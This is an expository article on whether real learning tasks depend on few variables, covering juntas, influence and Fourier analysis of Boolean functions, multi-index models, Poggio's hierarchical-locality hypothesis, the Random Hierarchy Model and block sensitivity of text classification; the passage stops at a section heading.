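# Whether language, image and tabular tasks depend on few variables, as juntas do

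## What a junta is, and other ways a task can be simple

A junta is a function of many inputs whose value depends on only a few of them. If a bank's records have 500 columns and its lending rule uses only income, debt and age, the rule is a junta, because changing the other 497 columns never changes the decision. The word comes from politics, where a junta is a small group that rules a country. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on functions of bits, traces the term's mathematical use to a 2001 paper by Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky.

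In 1994, before such functions were called juntas, Blum and Langley asked how a program could learn one from random labelled examples without being told which inputs matter. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) presents their problem as an illustration of why learning is hard when most features are irrelevant. Theorists have worked on the problem since 1994, and researchers now also use it to study how neural networks find the relevant features.

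Juntas are also useful for testing interpretability tools (methods for finding out what a trained model relies on), because the experimenter chooses the relevant inputs and can compare the tool's output with them. This is hard to do with real data, where nobody knows for certain which inputs a good answer should depend on. *WISCA* (2025) tests a method that merges several explanations of one model, using tables in which each label is computed from 3 or 4 columns and another 16 to 72 columns are noise. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) uses random juntas, made by picking a random set of inputs and flipping a coin to set the output for each combination of their values. A function made this way may ignore some of the chosen inputs, so the experimenter still has to check which ones matter. With three inputs, 38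 of the 256 possible functions, or about 15%, ignore at least one.

How far success on such a test carries over to real work depends on how closely real tasks resemble juntas. People often reply that real tasks are "low-dimensional", but that can mean at least six different things, and a task can be low-dimensional in one sense and not in another.

### Influence and the Fourier expansion

A function f that takes n bits, each +1 or −1, and outputs +1 or −1 is a k-junta if there are k positions i1, …, ik and a function g of k bits such that f(x) = g(x at i1, …, x at ik) for every input x. The positions must be the same for every input. Every function of n bits is an n-junta, so the description is meaningful only when k is much smaller than n.

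A variable is relevant if flipping it changes the output for at least one setting of the others. One setting in a thousand is enough, so relevance carries no information about how often a variable matters. Influence does. The influence of bit i is the probability, over a uniformly random input, that flipping bit i flips the output, and the total influence is the sum over all bits:

I(f) = Σᵢ Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

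Total influence is the average, over all inputs, of the number of single bits whose flip would change the output. A function can have many relevant bits but low total influence. In an AND of 11 bits, every bit is relevant, but flipping one changes the output only when the other ten are all true, which happens for one in 1,024 inputs. The total influence is therefore 11/1,024, or about 0.01.

The Fourier expansion is a way of writing f as a polynomial. Every function of n bits equals, in exactly one way, a weighted sum of products of its inputs:

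f(x) = Σ c(S) · (product of the bits in S), with S running over all 2ⁿ subsets of the inputs

Each product is a parity. It equals +1 when an even number of the bits in S are −1, and −1 otherwise. The weight c(S) is the average of f(x) times that parity over all inputs, so it measures how well f correlates with the parity. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3. The degree of f is the size of the largest subset whose weight is not zero, which is 3 for this majority vote.

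For a function with outputs ±1, the squared weights add up to 1, and the total influence is Σ |S| · c(S)². This is the average size of the subsets in the expansion, weighted by c(S)². For the three-bit majority it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, which matches the sum of the directly counted influences, ½ for each of the three bits.

### Four functions of eleven bits

Functions of eleven bits are enough to show how the claims differ. The first example is an AND of three of the bits, which ignores the other eight. Flipping one of the three changes the output only when the other two are both true, which happens a quarter of the time, so the total influence is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The expansion has degree 3 and 8 terms, one for each subset of the three bits.

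An address function on 11 bits uses the first three as a binary number that selects one of the other eight, called data bits, and outputs the selected bit. Computing the output requires reading only the three address bits and the selected data bit. The selected bit varies with the input, however, so all 11 bits matter on some inputs. Boolean Zoo's *Address*, an entry in an online catalogue of Boolean functions, gives each bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. Flipping an address bit selects another, independent data bit, which differs from the first half the time, so each address bit has influence ½. A data bit matters only when it is selected, so each has influence ⅛. The total influence is 3 × ½ + 8 × ⅛ = 2.5.

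The Fourier expansion of the address function confirms this. Write the address bits as x1, x2, x3 and let y(a) be the data bit at address a = (a1, a2, a3). Then

f = Σₐ y(a) · (1 + a1x1)(1 + a2x2)(1 + a3x3) / 8

because the product of brackets equals 8 when the address is a and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out gives eight products for each of the eight addresses. That makes 64 terms, all with weight +⅛ or −⅛. Eight of them involve one bit, 24 two bits, 24 three and 8 four, so the average size is (8 + 48 + 72 + 32)/64 = 2.5 again.

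In a majority vote of all 11 bits, flipping one bit changes the outcome only when the other ten split five to five. That happens in 252 of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits, so the total influence is 11 × 252/1,024, or about 2.71. In the parity of all 11 bits, flipping any bit always changes the answer, so the total influence is 11, the largest possible value.

| Function of 11 bits | Relevant variables | Bits to read, worst case | Degree | Fourier terms | Total influence |
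|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 3 bits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 |
| Address (3 address bits, 8 data bits) | 11 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 3 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/8 = 2.5 |
| Majority | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1,024 | 11 × 252/1,024 ≈ 2.71 |
| Parity | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 × 1 = 11 |

The address function and majority have nearly equal total influence only when they have few variables. With ten address bits, the address function has 1,034 variables and a total influence of 6, while a majority vote of 1,035 bits has a total influence of about 26, because majority's total influence grows with the square root of the number of variables.

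### Six claims behind "low-dimensional"

The AND is the only function in the table that is a junta in the useful sense, meaning that it depends on a small, fixed set of variables. Being a junta is the strongest of the claims about the function itself, and it implies several others. A k-junta can be computed by reading at most k bits, and its degree and total influence are both at most k.

Each output of the address function depends on only a few inputs, but which inputs these are varies from case to case. This can be called per-input sparsity. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) includes a synthetic dataset with this structure, in which the value of a single feature, the gate, determines which of the others matter for each case. Per-input sparsity does not make a function a junta in any practical sense. With 20 address bits, the address function has 1,048,596 relevant variables,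 even though reading 21 of them is enough to determine the output in any one case.

Some implications still hold. Suppose a program chooses each bit to read based on the earlier ones and never reads more than d bits. Then, as O'Donnell shows, the function it computes has degree at most d, and its total influence is at most its degree. The number of relevant variables is at most 2^d − 1, because the program has at most that many points at which it can read a bit. Majority on 11 bits can't be computed with so few reads, since the result is certain only after at least six matching votes, and in the worst case only after all 11 have been read.

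Majority is simple in a different way, because it depends only on the sum of its inputs. A multi-index function depends on its inputs only through a few linear combinations of them. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows, one for each combination, and r is much smaller than the number of inputs. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025), one of many papers on learning such functions, treats the model as formalizing the common assumption that real-world data have hidden lower-dimensional structure. Every k-junta is a multi-index function with k directions, since the rows of L can pick out the k variables. The converse is false, since majority has one direction but 11 relevant variables. Per-input sparsity doesn't guarantee few directions either. If the formula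 for the address function above takes real numbers instead of bits, it needs at least 11 directions.

On bits, though, the multi-index claim rules out almost nothing unless g is also simple. If the 11 bits have weights 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 1,024, each of the 2,048 possible inputs has a different weighted sum, so any function of the bits is a function of that one sum. Parity depends only on the unweighted sum, but its g changes sign each time the sum rises by 1. The number of directions is a well-defined property of the task only under certain conditions on the inputs. One sufficient condition, given by Bruna and Hsu, is that the possible inputs fill an open, convex region of space. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) accordingly uses real-valued inputs, though its outputs are ±1.

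A task may also depend on many variables that interact only in small groups. A credit score that adds up points for 11 yes-or-no answers has 11 relevant variables but degree 1, and its degree would still be 1 with 11,000 answers. If a function has only two output values, however, its degree limits the number of relevant variables. O'Donnell proves that such a function of degree k has at most k · 2^(k−1) relevant variables, a theorem he credits to Nisan and Szegedy. At degree 4 the limit is 32, and the address function uses 11. A yes-or-no function of low degree must therefore be a junta, though possibly one with many relevant variables. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) describes functions of degree k with at least 1.5 · 2^k − 2 relevant variables, so any such limit must grow exponentially with degree.

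It therefore matters whether "low-order interactions" describes a score or the decision made from it. Majority on 11 bits is a degree-1 score with a cut-off at zero. The cut-off raises the degree to 11 and the number of terms from 11 to 1,024, although the 11 single-bit terms still hold about two-thirds of the squared weight. A researcher who measured only the final decisions could easily report high-order interactions in a task whose score has none.

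A function with low total influence is also close to a junta, in a weak sense. By Friedgut's theorem, which O'Donnell covers, a function with total influence k agrees with some junta on at most 2^O(k/ε) variables for all but a fraction ε of inputs. For a total influence of 2.5 and an error of 1%, the exponent is a constant multiple of 250, so the bound is too large to rule out anything for any existing dataset.

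Parity satisfies none of the claims so far except the degenerate version of "few directions". It is still easy to compute with ten exclusive-or (XOR) steps, where the first combines two bits and each later step combines the previous result with the next bit. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many small functions, each of which takes a bounded number of inputs or earlier results. Parity fits this definition, and so does the address function, which can be built from seven switches that each use one address bit to choose between two values. A junta also fits if k stays bounded as n grows, but parity shows that a compositionally sparse function need not be a junta. The class is very large: Danhofer and colleagues prove that it contains every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

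The staircase function is a narrower kind of hierarchy. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) gives the model case x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2⋯xk, where each product of two or more bits is another product in the sum multiplied by one more bit.

The remaining claim, that data lie near a low-dimensional surface, describes the inputs and doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. In photographs of one white disc on a black wall, the disc's height and its distance from the left edge determine the whole picture, even though every pixel varies across the photographs. The label could still be a very complicated function of those two numbers, such as the colour of the square under the disc's centre on a very fine chessboard. Conversely, an AND of three bits is a simple function even when the inputs are independent coin flips that occupy all 2,048 corners of the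 cube.

Different functions can also agree on every input in the data. If all 11 bits are always copies of one another, each of the four functions in the table returns the common bit. An experimenter with only those data could not tell parity from an AND.

### The choice of variables

Nearly all of these descriptions depend on the choice of variables. For example, the 11 bits can be replaced by their running parities, z1 = x1, z2 = x1x2, and so on up to z11, the product of all the bits. This loses no information, because each original bit after the first is the product of two neighbouring z's. The parity of all 11 bits is now z11, a junta with one relevant variable and a total influence of 1. An AND of bits 4, 7 and 10 goes from three relevant variables to six (z3, z4, z6, z7, z9 and z10), and its total influence doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. Both functions keep the same number of Fourier terms,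 because a change of this kind moves each weight to a different subset without altering its size.

Real tasks offer the same choice, usually without such a simple way to translate between the options. One can describe a photograph by its pixels, its edges or the objects it shows. Whether it shows a dog depends on one variable if the variables are objects, but no small fixed set of pixels determines the answer, because the dog may be anywhere in the picture. Text can be described as a string of characters, a string of words or a mixture of topics. Whether an article is about sport depends on one variable if the variables are topics, but on hundreds if they are words, because each word gives only a little evidence.

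Bruna and Hsu allow for this with a more general form, f(x) = g(Φ(x)), in which Φ is a feature map, possibly non-linear, that turns the raw input into a few new variables. They require, informally, that Φ be simpler than f. Without some such condition, we could take the correct label as a new variable, and every yes-or-no task would be a junta with k = 1. So the claim that a task depends on few variables has content only if someone fixed the variables beforehand or can compute them by a process much simpler than solving the task.

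### "Can change the output" and "improves prediction"

The definition of a relevant variable above depends only on the function. A bit is relevant if flipping it can change the output. Statisticians more often ask whether a variable improves prediction, given everything else in the data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these and several other meanings by what would make a variable irrelevant under each. The first two meanings agree when the bits are uniformly random and the label has no noise, because every input can then occur, so a predictor without a relevant bit will sometimes be wrong.

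The two meanings of "relevant" differ when one variable duplicates another. Raskutti and colleagues take two inputs that are always equal, x1 = x2, and the function ½x1 + ½x2. Changing either input alone would change the output, so both are relevant in the first meaning. But a predictor can drop either one without losing accuracy. Neighbouring pixels come close to this, as do columns that record the same fact in different units.

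Testing variables one at a time causes a different error, because it misses variables that are informative only in combination. If the label is the XOR of two independent fair bits, neither bit alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* includes a test of this type with 12 features in six pairs. The signal is in the products within pairs, and screening single features finds nothing.

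Whether a variable is needed also depends on the type of model. In another example from Raskutti and colleagues, the label is x1² and the table contains a column x2 equal to x1². That column adds no information beyond x1, but a linear model needs it because it cannot square x1.

Per-input sparsity can be ambiguous in the same way. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses synthetic tables in which each case's group determines which features generate its label. In one design, all four core features also shift with the group. A feature outside the set that generates the label can then help predict it by revealing the case's group. According to the paper, the generating set should therefore not be read as the one correct answer.

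In an experiment on a real task, changing an input to a fixed model tests whether that input can change the output, whereas deleting a column and retraining tests whether the column improves prediction. On correlated data, the second test can give a smaller count of relevant variables than the first, as with the duplicated inputs, or a larger one, as when a linear model predicts better with a column that the true rule does not require.

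## The hierarchical-locality hypothesis

A task that depends on every pixel or word can still be simple if it breaks up into small steps that each take only a few inputs. Tomaso Poggio, who studies brains and learning machines at MIT, has defended versions of this idea with colleagues for a decade. Some versions are much stronger than others. One is a substantial claim about the world, while another holds for anything a computer can do in reasonable time.

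### A strong form and a weak form

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, introduced "hierarchically local compositional functions". Their standard example has eight inputs:

f(x1, …, x8) = h3( h21( h11(x1, x2), h12(x3, x4) ), h22( h13(x5, x6), h14(x7, x8) ) )

In the strong form, hierarchical locality, small functions combine neighbouring inputs, then neighbouring results, until one value remains. With a local arity (the number of inputs per small function) of 2, n inputs take n − 1 small functions in log₂ n levels. The local arity can be any fixed number, such as 9 for a patch of three by three pixels.

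The weak form is compositional sparsity as Danhofer and colleagues define it, in which the few inputs to each step may come from anywhere. They note that earlier work called such functions "hierarchically local". Because of that name, readers may take evidence for one form as evidence for the other.

Parity, majority and the address function show the difference. Suppose the 11 input bits are in a row, and a program must summarise eight neighbouring bits before combining them with the other three. For parity, it needs only two different summaries, odd and even. For majority, it needs five, for at most two ones, exactly three, exactly four, exactly five, and at least six. For the address function, it needs all 256 if the eight are the data bits, because the address could select any of them. The address function has the weak form but compresses badly along the row.

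So the strong form needs a limit on how much a group of neighbours passes up to the next level. Otherwise every function would fit, because each step could pass up all of its inputs. A tight limit makes the claim very restrictive. For example, if each step passes up a single bit, a fixed binary tree on 16 bits has 15 steps with 16 possible functions each, so it can compute at most 16¹⁵ = 2⁶⁰ of the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ Boolean functions on 16 bits.

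The definition in *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) is too narrow if taken literally. It requires the composition to have "fixed depth", which allows only juntas. For example, with three inputs per step and four levels, the output can depend on at most 3⁴ = 81 input variables, however long the input is. The paper's main theorem lets depth grow with the input, so Poggio presumably intended the wider definition.

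### Reasons from physics and from the brain

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for an explanation in physics, where things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. They study surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of an input given its label and corresponds to energy in physics. The energy functions physicists use are mostly polynomials of degree 2 to 4, and locality removes most of their coefficients. A general quadratic in 1,000 successive air-pressure readings from a microphone has 501,501 coefficients. About 2,000 remain if only neighbouring readings interact, and 3 remain if the rule is also the same at every moment.

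This argument doesn't lead to a hierarchy, though. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" for a picture equal its surprisal given "dog" minus its surprisal given "cat", plus a constant. If each surprisal is a sum of terms in neighbouring pixels, so is the difference, and a classifier can just add up these terms across the picture. Its score then has low degree and many relevant variables, but no levels.

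Lin and colleagues argue separately for the levels, on the grounds that data are generated in stages. In their toy example, the choice of cat or dog sets the animal's colouring, shape and posture. Ray tracing turns these into an image, and later stages move and rescale it and add a background. They prove that a classifier can undo such stages one at a time without losing any further information about the label. But a stage may involve the whole image, so each step may need many inputs. Poggio and colleagues state in a footnote that this kind of composition is not hierarchical locality and that their theorems can't support claims about it.

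Lin and colleagues also caution that locality should be judged case by case, because what remains of a simple physical system is usually complicated if we discard some of its variables or observe only functions of them. Photographs are a difficult case because pixels are functions of surfaces and lights that the camera doesn't record separately. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises the related objection that the functions of real interest recognise dog-scale objects from pixel-scale input, and that low polynomial order is not what distinguishes them.

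Poggio and colleagues also find the argument from physics unsatisfactory. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid changes according to nearby cells only, yet suitable starting patterns can carry out any computation. Local rules therefore exclude very little if they are repeated often enough. They conjecture instead that the structure comes from the brain. Because a nerve cell can't connect to everything in an image, evolution produced local algorithms that solve enough of the problems that matter for survival, and language and the questions people ask about pictures reflect those algorithms. They add that calling an image compositional is misleading, since only a function of the image, such as the answer to a question about it, can be compositional.

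They don't claim to have shown any of this rigorously. If the conjecture is right, the strong form should hold mainly for labels that people assign by looking, listening or reading. The conjecture gives no particular reason to expect the same structure in loan defaults or disease risks, and the columns of a table have no natural neighbours.

### The approximation theorem

The central mathematical result is about how large a network must be to represent a function. It doesn't cover whether training would find that network.

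Poggio and colleagues ask how many units a network needs to approximate a function to within ε at every input. The function has n variables, each between −1 and 1, and m bounded derivatives. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, and no smaller order is enough for every such function. If the function is a binary tree of two-variable functions with m bounded derivatives each, a deep network with matching connections needs only on the order of (n − 1) · ε^(−2/m) units.

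The proof applies the result for shallow networks to each small function. Each has two inputs, so a block of about ε^(−2/m) units approximates it to within ε, and the network has n − 1 such blocks. Because the small functions aren't too steep, an error in one block causes at most a proportionate error in the next, so the final error is at most a constant times ε.

With 16 inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, the shallow network needs on the order of 10¹⁶ units and the deep network needs on the order of 15 × 100 = 1,500. Danhofer and colleagues count parameters instead of units and use n, the number of inputs, in place of n − 1 for the deep network. Their figures are 10¹⁶ for the shallow network and 1,600 for the deep one.

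These figures leave out constants, which can be large. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a formula for how errors accumulate. If each of the four levels can double an error from below, errors of ε at every level add up to as much as (1 + 2 + 4 + 8)ε = 15ε. To keep the final error at 0.1, each block then needs about 150² = 22,500 units, and the whole network needs about 340,000. That is over 200 times the estimate without constants, but still far below 10¹⁶.

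The deep network's advantage also depends heavily on smoothness. With m = 8 instead of 1, the estimates are 10² = 100 for the shallow network and 15 × 10^(1/4), or about 27, for the deep one. With a gap this small, the omitted constants could determine which is smaller.

Not every tree-shaped function needs 10¹⁶ units in a shallow network. That figure is the worst case over all smooth functions of 16 variables. Adding 16 numbers has the tree structure, but a single linear unit can do it. Poggio and colleagues accept that depth doesn't help with addition, and treat multiplication as the typical function where it does. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying n variables in a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, which is 65,536 for n = 16. A deep network can multiply the numbers two at a time, using four neurons per multiplication, so the 15 multiplications take a little over 60 neurons.

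The smoothness assumption also limits how much information a summary can carry, as the strong form requires. A single real number could hold all 16 inputs in its digits, but a function that unpacked them would be extremely steep. Derivatives have no direct meaning for text and other discrete inputs, so the limit there has to be on the number of different symbols a step can pass upward.

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with more parameters than training examples by limiting the overall size of the weights instead of their number. The number of examples required then grows exponentially with the number of inputs per step, not with the total number of inputs. This paper, too, assumes that every small function has some smoothness, and roughness compounds across steps. If three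 successive steps each have smoothness ½, the bound uses ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ for the first.

### Every efficient computation has the weak form

The weak form follows from how computers work, so it needs no support from data. Danhofer and colleagues prove that it covers every polynomial-time function by translating programs into small circuits.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a strip of cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell per step. If we count the head's position and internal state as part of the contents of the cell where it stands, then what a cell holds after a step depends only on what it and its two neighbours held before. In T steps the head can reach only about T cells, so the run fits into a table with roughly T rows, one per step, and T columns, one per cell. A run of 1,000 steps takes about a million entries. Each entry is a fixed function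 of three entries in the row above, and because entries hold a fixed number of bits, a few two-input gates can compute it.

Danhofer and colleagues use a translation that needs fewer gates, on the order of T log T, or about 10,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. They then replace any gate with k inputs with a tree of k − 1 two-input gates. If T is polynomial in the length of the input, so is the number of gates. The circuit has no loops and every gate takes two inputs, so it meets the definition. Poggio extends the argument to real-valued functions at any chosen precision and replaces each gate with a small group of artificial neurons.

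Each entry in the Turing machine's table depends on only three neighbours, so requiring single steps to be local restricts almost nothing. The table's last row is as wide as its first, whereas each level of Poggio's tree has half as many values as the level below. The restriction in the strong form therefore comes from merging neighbours into fewer and fewer summaries of limited size.

The weak form therefore excludes no task that a computer can carry out efficiently, including encryption as well as parity. A phone encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, using a manageable number of small steps, yet cipher designers aim for outputs from which no one without the key can learn anything about the rule. Recognising dogs and encrypting messages are both compositionally sparse, so this property can't explain why networks learn only the first from examples. Poggio and colleagues had already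 warned that composition in this broad sense guarantees nothing about approximation, and that the theory needs narrower classes such as the hierarchically local functions.

### Small circuits that nobody can learn from examples

Danhofer and colleagues write that compositional sparsity explains how a network of moderate size can represent a function, but they concede that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the function efficiently from input-output pairs.

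They support this with a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If one-way functions exist, there are families of functions with small circuits that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, however it represents what it has learned. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient program can invert them except on a negligible share of cases. The argument uses functions that are chosen by a secret key and have outputs no efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. A program that learned to predict the outputs for new inputs would be such a test, so no efficient program can do it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography relies on them.

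The result rules out any single method that works for all small circuits. Some subclasses may still be learnable, and Danhofer and colleagues give staircase functions as one example.

Functions can become much easier to learn when the training data include intermediate results. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers training examples that carry many labels, each a simple function of the input or of simpler labels. He proves that a residual network (a deep network whose layers add corrections to what they receive) can learn all the labels when trained layer by layer, without knowing which ones are simple. Every circuit of polynomial size has a set of extra labels that makes it learnable this way. For parity, these could be the running parities. Without extra labels, Daniely considers a cryptographic function likely intractable to learn. He suggests that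 real data often contain such labels, because people label wheels and windows as well as cars, and because the internet holds labels at every level of difficulty.

Poggio's later papers make stronger claims. The 2025 paper concludes that efficient computability also leads to efficient optimisation, and the 2026 paper argues that gradient-based training avoids exponential computation because the number of parameters isn't exponential. This can't be true in general if one-way functions exist, since the Goldreich functions would then be unlearnable despite having few gates. Even 15 gates in a known tree allow up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, so having few gates doesn't make the search short either. The 2026 paper also makes a more defensible claim, which assumes data that expose each small step. That claim doesn't settle whether ordinary training can find hidden steps without such data.

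### The Random Hierarchy Model

Besides small steps, the hypothesis needs two more conditions before it could explain learning. Neighbouring variables must pass only limited information to the next level, and the final labels must retain some trace of the hidden steps. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built an artificial task that meets both conditions, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

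The task has n_c classes and L levels, with a vocabulary of v symbols at each level. Each class can turn into any of m different groups of s symbols, each of these symbols into any of m groups of s symbols from the next vocabulary, and so on down to the bottom level. The experimenter draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. To make an example, the experimenter picks a class and chooses at random among the m options at every step. The bottom row of s^L symbols is the input, and the class is the label. No group can come from two different symbols, so the bottom row always determines the class.

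Cagnetta and colleagues call groups "synonyms" if they come from the same symbol, because exchanging one for another never changes the label. A program can classify an input by working upwards, replacing each group of s neighbours with the symbol it came from. This is the strong form of the hypothesis, with v possible summaries at each step. The label depends on all the inputs, so the task isn't a junta. For some settings every possible sequence of symbols occurs, so the inputs don't lie near a low-dimensional surface either.

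A learner sees only the bottom row and the class, but it can find synonyms by counting. When s = 2, for example, it can count how often each pair of symbols starts the row in each class. Because the rules are random, each class produces some pairs there more often than others. Two synonyms come from the same hidden symbol, which turns into either with equal probability, so their frequencies across the classes are identical. Pairs that aren't synonyms almost always have different frequencies. The learner can therefore group pairs with matching frequencies, replace each pair with its group's new symbol, which halves the length of the row, and start again.

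How many examples this takes depends on how large the differences are compared with chance variation in the counts. Each class leads to a given position through m^L possible sequences of choices, which end in mv different pairs, so each pair gets about m^L/(mv) of them. Random rules make this number vary between pairs by a relative amount of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). That is the signal, and it weakens with every level because more random choices average out. In P training examples, a given pair occurs with a given class about P/(n_c · m · v) times, so the relative noise is about 1/√(P/(n_c · m · v)). The two are equal when

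P = n_c · m^L

and v drops out. For 10 classes, m = 4 and pairs (s = 2), the formula gives 640 examples for three levels and 10,240 for five. The signal in the table also requires a vocabulary size, here 10.

| | L = 3 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the input | 8 | 32 |
| Possible inputs | 163,840 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Examples needed, n_c · m^L | 640 | 10,240 |
| Signal: relative variation between pairs | 79% | 20% |
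| Times each pair occurs with each class | 1.6 | 25.6 |

The derivation assumes a large m, so its numbers for small cases are rough. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, with one more layer than the hierarchy. They counted the training examples needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. This number still followed n_c · m^L closely, whatever the vocabulary size. At about the same number of examples, the outputs of the networks' inner layers stopped changing when one synonym replaced another. Networks with only two layers needed to train on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

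Their most informative experiment removes the correlations and keeps the hierarchy. They chose rules under which every group is equally common in every class, so counting groups doesn't help identify the class. Deep networks failed too, with errors close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the smallest case of this variant, with m = v = n_c = 2. Both versions have the same tree and equally small steps, so only the correlation between parts of the input and the label can explain why one is learnable and the other isn't.

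Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that roughly m^L examples are enough for a deep convolutional network that learns one layer at a time. Their general method for such proofs also requires the label to correlate with the lower-level parts. They assume that the group size s is known, so that the network's patches line up exactly with the true groups, which is not guaranteed in real data.

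Cagnetta and colleagues also apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, it gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, because they chose reasonable values for L and m rather than measuring them. With L = 4, the same range of m would give 6,250 to about 506,000 examples.

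Photographs also differ from the model in that a small shift, such as moving a dog's ear by a pixel, doesn't change the label. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, add this property by placing each informative symbol among s₀ blanks, at a position that varies between examples. This also gives the task a kind of per-input sparsity. With s = 2, s₀ = 1 and five levels, only 32 of the 1,024 positions carry information, and which ones they are varies. The blanks multiply the number of examples needed by about (s₀ + 1)² for convolutional networks, and by about (s₀ + 1)^L for networks that have local connections but learn separate filters for each position. In this example, those factors are 4 and 32, ignoring constants. The networks became insensitive to small shifts and to synonyms at the same number of training examples.

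### What would count as evidence for the strong form

The success of deep networks on a task is not evidence for hierarchical locality, since any program that does the task has the weak form. Poggio's 2026 paper predicts that one should be able to remove most weights from a language model's feed-forward layers with little loss, but this would not be evidence for hierarchical locality either. It would show that the model has a sparse version, but the remaining connections could link distant words as easily as neighbouring ones. If the removal failed, that would not contradict the theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function, and training might arrive at a dense one.

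A more direct test is to measure how much information a block of neighbouring features has to pass to the rest of the computation. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023) uses entanglement, a measure from quantum physics, to quantify the dependence between one group of features and all the others. It proves that low entanglement across certain splits of the data, including splits into contiguous blocks, is with high probability necessary and sufficient for a locally connected network to be capable of near-optimal accuracy. For the strong form, the useful comparison is between blocks of neighbours and equally large groups of features picked at random. If entanglement is low for the blocks and much higher for the random groups, the arrangement of the data matters. If it's low for both, the task is simple in some way that doesn't depend on which features are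 neighbours.

Comparing networks can also help test the hypothesis, if the comparison isolates the right property. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one of which learned separate filters for each position. Both did clearly better than fully connected networks with two or five layers. This suggests that local connections matter even without shared filters. Tests with shuffled pixels or with diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) address the same point. But Poggio and colleagues didn't include a shallow network with local connections, so their result fits a flat sum of local evidence as well as it fits a hierarchy.

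Evidence for the levels has to come from how parts combine. If the structure is flat, each small patch or phrase contributes evidence independently, and a classifier that adds up these contributions should do about as well as one that sees the whole input. If the structure is hierarchical, a part's effect depends on its neighbours, and the resulting group's effect depends on neighbouring groups, so accuracy should keep rising as the classifier can combine larger regions. Some groups of neighbouring parts should then also be synonyms, meaning that one can replace another without changing the label, whatever surrounds them. Cagnetta and colleagues propose looking for such synonyms in language models.

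## How many parts of a sentence can change its label

Replacing part of a text and checking whether the label changes is also a way to measure how complex a language task is. An early study, *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021), estimated for 15 tasks how many separate parts of a text could each change its label. A task that depends on only a few words must score low, but a task in which many words repeat the same evidence may also score low, so a low score does not show that a task depends on few words.

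### Block sensitivity

Total influence is the average number of bits whose flip would change a function's output. Hahn and colleagues adapt it to text in two ways. They weight each change by its plausibility, because texts that nobody would write have little bearing on how hard a task is. They also allow changes to whole phrases. In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", almost any adjective that fits in place of "gorgeous" is also favourable, but a writer could replace all three adjectives with something negative.

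Let f(x) be the label of a text x with n words, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let P be a set of word positions. Keep the words outside P, draw new words for P from those that would naturally occur with the kept ones, and call the variance of the resulting labels s(f, x, P). The block sensitivity of f at x is

bs(f, x) = max [ s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, P_k) ]

where the maximum is over all ways of dividing the n positions into separate blocks P₁, …, P_k. A block adds 0 if no plausible replacement changes the label, and 1 if the new label is equally likely to be −1 or 1.

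The study sampled ten replacements for "funny" in the favourable review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". They included "bleak" (label −1), "true" (0.5) and "honest" (1), and the ten labels had a variance of 0.58. Over the whole review, the study found three separate blocks that could each turn the label negative, and a block sensitivity of 1.88. The "gorgeous" review had only one such block and a block sensitivity of 0.93.

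A k-junta can't score above k, because only blocks that contain a relevant position add to the score, and each adds at most 1. A task with equally many positive and negative texts can't score much below 1, because the whole text can be a single block. The 0.93 is therefore close to the minimum.

### Scores on 15 tasks

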